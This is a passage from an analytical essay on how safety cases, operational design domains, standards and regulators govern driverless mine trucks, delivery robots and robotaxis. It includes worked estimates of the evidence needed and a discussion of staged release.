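There are two reasons for caution. Waymo may have started in cities partly because most customers wanted short trips. Fewer manoeuvres also don't guarantee fewer kinds of event, as the closed lanes and the police traffic break showed.

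Even so, the phrase "fewer edge cases" conflates how many kinds of event a vehicle can meet with what happens when it misjudges one.

| Setting | Kinds of event | Usual result of an unnecessary stop | Worst common result of failing to stop | Driverless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed warehouse floor | Few | An order waits | Damaged goods | Kiva's robots, before 2012 |
| Open-pit mine | Fairly few | Lost production | A death, if anyone is nearby | 2008 |
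| Pavement delivery | Many | A late parcel | A bump or a fall | Thousands in use |
| City street | Very many | Blocked traffic | A death | 2020 |
| Freeway | Fewer manoeuvres, but surprises such as closures | A possible high-speed crash | Several deaths | 2025 |

Delivery robots are the best test because they meet many kinds of event but their mistakes do little harm. A pavement has dogs, children, kerbs, café tables and cyclists, and the robot's operator controls none of them. The United States nevertheless has an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 pavement robots, according to ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?*, which calls them a much simpler technology than cars. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 56 joules of energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 190,000. The robot's software can therefore make misjudgements that would be unacceptable in a car.

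ChinaTalk also reports that more than 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles were operating in over 100 Chinese city zones by the end of 2024, about ten times the number of driverless mine trucks GlobalData had counted in China in July. These vehicles use roads, so their mistakes can be more serious than a pavement robot's, and cities may have chosen easy zones for them. But they carry no passengers, and delaying a parcel is less serious than stranding a person.

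The table's dates and numbers fit how much trouble an unnecessary stop causes better than how many kinds of event can occur. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the table covers only five settings and I chose which to include.

### How much of the lead edge cases explain

Komatsu's first commercial trucks came about 12 years before Waymo's driverless service, and control of the site probably explains most of the gap. Mines could use much cruder software because they had removed strangers from the road and could let a truck stop in any uncertain situation. Lack of money doesn't explain the gap, because investors have funded robotaxis through years of losses. In 2025 WeRide spent 1.4 billion yuan on research and development, about twice its total revenue, according to City News Service. Permits don't explain it either, since the cars weren't ready.

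Edge cases explain much less of what has happened since. Fleet size, equipment prices and access to capital better fit the pattern among mines, including the late start at Kalgoorlie and the surge in China. On public roads, permits and public confidence have become more important as the cars have improved, but the return of the closed-lane problem shows that edge cases can still halt a service.

It is harder to tell how much of the 12 years is due to fewer kinds of event and how much to less harmful mistakes, because fencing off a site produces both. A mine could separate them by publishing the cause and length of every unplanned stop. If trucks rarely met anything they couldn't identify, the limited range of events would explain most of the 12 years. If they stopped often and the list of causes kept growing, the low harm of stopping would explain most of it. Jimblebar's trucks stopped even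 for tumbleweeds, which suggests that being able to stop with little harm mattered a good deal.

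## What a safety case has to show on a road and on a closed site

A mine operator can justify driverless trucks with a shorter argument than a robotaxi company needs, because the operator decides who is on the road. Both make their case in a document called a safety case, which has three parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "a loaded truck stops before it reaches a vehicle in its lane". Evidence is what engineers measured, perhaps in 200 braking tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the tests might have used the heaviest load and the steepest, wettest road that the mine allows, so any other permitted stop would be shorter.

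The argument is the easiest part to get wrong. If engineers ran all 200 tests on a dry road, the measurements could be accurate but the claim could still be false. Engineers therefore split a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence that someone can check.

A highway bill in the US Congress would require a safety case for driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, a manufacturer would have to argue that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The case would cover the hardware, the software, the operational design domain (ODD), hazards, cybersecurity and skills such as recognising school buses.

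### A skeleton for a mine haul road

Suppose the main claim is that driverless trucks on one haul road are very unlikely to injure anyone while they work inside their autonomous operating zone. A minimal case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on foot in the zone, and no untracked vehicle enters, while trucks can move | Gates, locked areas and escorts keep them out | Gate records, surprise audits, a count of every breach |
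| Trucks keep clear of tracked vehicles | The control system reserves lanes and slows trucks near other vehicles | Braking tests on the worst permitted road; surveys that compare the map with the ground |
| A truck that loses contact stops, and stays stopped while people approach | The truck brakes by itself, and staff suspend it before boarding | Tests that cut the radio link; checks on recovery work |
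| Trucks run only in the stated conditions | Staff lower speeds or stop work when it rains | Road inspections; records of stoppages |

Each of the last three claims failed in a different accident in Western Australia. The map showed a junction that did not exist, stopped trucks drove off while operators were boarding, and nobody slowed the trucks for rain.

None of the claims depends on a truck recognising a person. The safety case depends mostly on the boundary and the separation between vehicles, and a mine can test both quickly. If vehicles pass through the gates 500 times a day, then after 60 days without an improper entry the mine can be 95% confident that fewer than one entry in 10,000 goes wrong. The same calculation applies to crash-free miles, but vehicles pass through the gates hundreds of times a day. The result holds only if the auditors can detect improper entries, and the count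 starts again if the mine moves its gates or changes its procedures.

### A skeleton for a city robotaxi service

A robotaxi company might claim that its service, in one city and under stated conditions, injures people less often than competent human drivers would.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car handles the situations engineers know about | Engineers have listed them, and the car copes with each | Simulation, test tracks, supervised driving |
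| Situations nobody has thought of add little risk | New kinds of surprise have become rare on these roads | Surprises per million miles, sorted into known and new kinds |
| The car notices when it has left its ODD or can't interpret a scene | Several independent signals reveal the problem | Real and staged encounters, including those the car missed |
| What it does next is safe | It stops or leaves where that won't cause harm | Stopping tests; helpers' response times on the busiest evenings |
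| The company catches whatever gets through | It monitors the fleet and can halt the service | Time from first incident to repair; number of repeats |

On a road, the safety case depends mainly on unknown situations and on whether the car notices trouble. If a fleet drives a million miles under supervision without meeting a new kind of surprise, new kinds probably occur fewer than three times per million miles. If one in 100 of them injured somebody, they would add at most 0.03 injury crashes per million miles, less than 1% of the human benchmark of 3.77.

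Nobody has measured the one in 100, so the result may be weaker than it looks. The rarest situations may also be the most dangerous, and a storm or a power cut can produce many of them at once. The company also has to recognise a surprise when it happens, which is difficult if the car gets through it by luck.

### The operational design domain is a claim too

Both skeletons assume that the vehicle stays within its ODD, which is itself a claim, and someone has to enforce the ODD's limits. On a mine, the operator enforces them. In a city, the company sets them in software and decides when to pause the service, and a regulator may impose tighter limits.

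The car also has to detect when it has crossed a limit, which is much easier for some limits than for others.

| Limit | How the car can tell | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the service area | Its position on the stored map | Whether the routing software obeys the limit |
| Snow widely covering the road | Cameras, wheel slip, weather reports | How much snow counts as "widely" |
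| Flooded lane | Cameras and lidar detect the water's surface | How deep the water is |
| Closed freeway lane | Cones, signs, notices from the highway department | Closures that crews haven't reported or finished marking |

A safety case for public roads has to show that the car will stay inside its mapped area, which a Waymo failed to do in October 2025 when a routing error sent it onto a freeway. Floods and closed lanes are harder to account for because they appear inside that area, on roads where the car drove properly the day before.

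This limits what a law about ODDs can achieve. The Stay in Your Lane Act, from Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require companies to define an ODD and would forbid driving outside it, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). Waymo's stated domain included freeways, so the law might not have barred its cars from entering closed lanes. Waymo could exclude closed lanes from the domain, but its cars would still have to recognise them to stay out.

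Testing that ability directly is faster than waiting for incidents. Suppose cars on freeways pass a lane closure every 2,000 miles. If they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000, they will make less than one wrong entry per 2 million freeway miles, compared with roughly one per 210,000 to 520,000 in autumn 2026. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 closures without a wrong entry, which would require 6 million miles of ordinary freeway driving. Twenty supervised cars, each visiting ten known closures a night, would pass that many in 15 nights.

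The closures would have to vary as much as real ones, and some should have lorries merging alongside. California's order to Waymo sets no such target and requires only "sufficient evidence" that the cars can operate safely on freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A safety case needs separate evidence for what happens when a vehicle leaves its ODD. A mine can stop every driverless machine in the zone. A robotaxi caught by sudden snow may have passengers on board and nowhere suitable to stop, and if it doesn't detect the snow, it won't start its exit procedure. Testing the procedure is therefore of little value without also testing the detection that triggers it. The trucks at Jimblebar had the same weakness, because they couldn't detect a wet road.

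### How much evidence carries over to another city

Insurers have to price a robotaxi service in a new city before the service has a record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, works out how much its record elsewhere should count. The paper uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Its crash rates are higher than the injury rates on Waymo's hub because they include minor crashes.

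The method is a standard one from insurance. It blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all the cities:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1. It rises as the city's record grows. It also rises when cities' true crash rates differ more, because the average is then a poorer estimate for any one city. The average here is 5.59 crashes per million miles.

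| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | *Z* | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even with 47 million miles driven in Phoenix, the city's own record gets less than half the weight, partly because crash rates varied between periods and software versions.

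Austin's rate is probably too high because Jang allocated the miles among cities by their shares of Waymo's all-time total, which understates the miles for a city that opened recently. By the same shares, Waymo had driven almost 11 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025, and public service there had opened only in March 2025. Austin's true mileage for a period running to April 2026 is therefore likely to be well above 7.3 million.

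To forecast crash rates in new cities, Jang scores how alike two cities are from their roads, population and human crash records. Phoenix and Austin score 0.91 out of 1, yet Austin's measured crash rate is 3.5 times Phoenix's. The mileage problem explains some of that gap. When Jang predicted each city's rate from the other three, a model with the similarity scores did no better than one without them. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show whether the scores help.

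The forecasts are therefore imprecise. Boston's runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, and Miami's from 0.05 to 11.3. Their central estimates, around 1, look much too low, since no city in the data had a rate below 2.9. They appear to leave out the model's adjustment for software version, which raises the rate about sixfold for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. The model also accounts for rain and fog but not snow, which Boston and Denver both get. Jang acknowledges that the model may miss risks specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

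How well the evidence in a safety case transfers to a new location depends on the claim it supports. Braking tests of a mine truck apply at another mine with the same truck, gradients and surface. Records showing that one mine's gates work are little evidence that another's will, because gates depend on each mine's staff and layout. Kodiak's 58,000 driverless hours on private oilfield roads are good evidence that its equipment survives dust, but weak evidence that its trucks can merge on a freeway.

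The method of building a safety case transfers between settings more easily than the evidence does. Hodge and colleagues describe SACE, an eight-stage procedure for autonomous systems in complex surroundings. These systems could include aircraft, underwater vehicles and medical robots. Scenario tests help to discover hazards in the second stage, probe the limits of safe operation in the seventh and check behaviour in the eighth. SACE doesn't supply the scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues say it gives little guidance on how to run the simulations. Designers of any of these machines would have the same problem as robotaxi designers if they couldn't fully describe where it would operate.

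### What the standards require

Four documents shape safety cases for road vehicles. They differ in what they ask for and in legal force.

| Document | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case, checked by an independent assessor | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards that arise without a fault, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Voluntary; published in 2022 |
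| ISO 34502 | Tests in scenarios that a competent driver could foresee and survive | Voluntary; published in 2022 |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Audited safety management, credible tests, a safety case and monitoring in service | Adopted in June 2026; not yet in force as a binding vehicle-approval regulation |

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, covers autonomous products in general. It mostly lists topics that a safety case must address, including what happens outside the ODD. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a crash rate, so a company can't meet it by passing a fixed test.

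ISO 21448 requires developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and the robotaxi company needs that search to support its claim about situations nobody has thought of. According to Hodge and colleagues, developers following the standard reduce the risk from the hazards they find until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

ISO 34502 covers limited-access highways and compares the system with a model of a competent, careful driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another car, travelling at 20 metres per second, cuts in ahead of it. If the modelled driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 19 metres before the speeds match. The system would therefore have to avoid a crash if the other car cut in 25 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 15 metres ahead.

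The UN rules use a similar test. Within its ODD, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026). The test works well for cut-ins, which testers can measure in traffic data. It is harder to apply to edge cases, because a company could argue after a crash that nobody would have foreseen the situation. The safety case has to show that the company looked for such situations, because otherwise the company could use the word "reasonably" to excuse a poor search.

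The two UN instruments have different legal effects. Under the global technical regulation, each participating country should begin adopting it into its own law. A country that can't should explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has told the UN working group that its national rule will follow the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

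The other instrument, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July and it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. That is later than UN News reported, which expected the new rules to take effect within about a month.

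Neither instrument settles who checks the safety case. Under the global technical regulation, a country can rely on government approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the United States does. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants any safety-case requirement to be compatible with self-certification. Self-certification is weakest for claims that outsiders can't test, such as the robotaxi company's claim about unknown situations.

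### California's targeted restrictions

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars, or 500,000 for autonomous heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred. The company must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

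The mileage helps find common faults but can't support the main claim. A clean record over 50,000 miles shows only that an event happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash 83% of the time. Most of the proof therefore has to come from the safety case.

The rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather instead of suspending its permit. In effect, the regulator can narrow the ODD when the evidence doesn't support part of it. The freeway order against Waymo did this while its city service continued. Police can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer in a formal notice. These notices give regulators a count of mistakes that didn't end in a crash.

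Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless vehicles electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The car receives the boundary as a message instead of having to perceive it. This would help around a burning building, but less in a power cut if the cars inside the area are already stuck.

Robotaxi companies must meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements as well as the DMV's, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

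### The federal position

The federal government doesn't require a safety case before a driverless vehicle goes into service. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and on its power to exempt unusual vehicles from existing standards. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports, which also cover driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

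Exemptions matter mainly for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Any conditions NHTSA attached to an exemption used to be fixed for the vehicle's whole life. It now issues operating permissions that it can widen or change as the technology develops. A company could start with a small, slow service in one area and ask for broader permission later.

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. A federal safety standard must use objective tests, which are easier to write for braking than for noticing an unfamiliar scene. According to the law firm Sidley, the agency expects to identify driving skills that will need assessment. The United States also voted for the UN technical regulation, but the vote doesn't change American law by itself.

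Congress has also considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have manufacturers certify their own safety cases and would raise the limit on vehicles with exemptions from 2,500 to 90,000. The limit doesn't apply to all driverless cars, since Waymo alone had 4,488 in its November recall. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. The highway bill with the truck rules cleared its committee in May but never reached a vote of the full House, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

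### The dispute over staged release

Staged release means starting with a small service, monitoring it, and expanding if the results are good. The pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended, NHTSA's exemption policy and California's permit phases all follow this approach. The argument for it is that some evidence exists only after release, such as the queue of cars waiting for help during the San Francisco power cut.

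The case against it is that other road users take part in the test without their consent. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, opposed the SELF DRIVE Act in a March letter to a House committee. The bill would let driverless trucks haul freight commercially while companies were still testing them. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that the association objected mainly to the lack of independent safety verification. Its members would compete with these trucks, and the companies on the other side would profit from them, but neither interest shows which side is right.

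Suppose a new service causes injury crashes at twice the human benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. The company raises the alarm if a crash count as high as its own would occur less than 5% of the time at the human rate.

| Miles driven in the stage | Extra injury crashes, compared with human drivers | Chance that the count reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 million | 4 | 48% |
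| 5 million | 19 | 97% |

A small first stage limits the harm but provides little evidence about injuries. By the time the crash count is reliable, there have been about 19 more injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's fleet drives 5 million miles in little more than a week, so a service that started at that size could cause the same harm before anyone had investigated the first crashes.

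Counting warning signs, such as illegal passes of school buses, reduces harm only if the company then stops expanding or pulls back. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in the summer, and the service stopped again only after 11 more incidents and an order from California.

Supporters of faster release point out that delay leads to deaths too. Reason puts annual deaths on American roads at about 40,000 and argues that self-driving cars could prevent many of them. If Waymo's hub figures are right, a year of driving at 4 million miles a week avoids roughly 650 injury crashes. That is a good reason to keep a service with a long, favourable record running, but it gives little support for releasing a new company's cars quickly, because the figure comes from Waymo's cars and nobody knows yet whether the newcomer's are as safe.

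Consumer Reports takes a position between the two sides: it supports reporting after release but wants someone other than the manufacturer to evaluate the safety case. That answers the truckers' main objection without requiring the impossible mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An outside evaluator could also hold the company to limits set in advance, such as the number of closed-lane entries that would end a stage. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, likewise describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.
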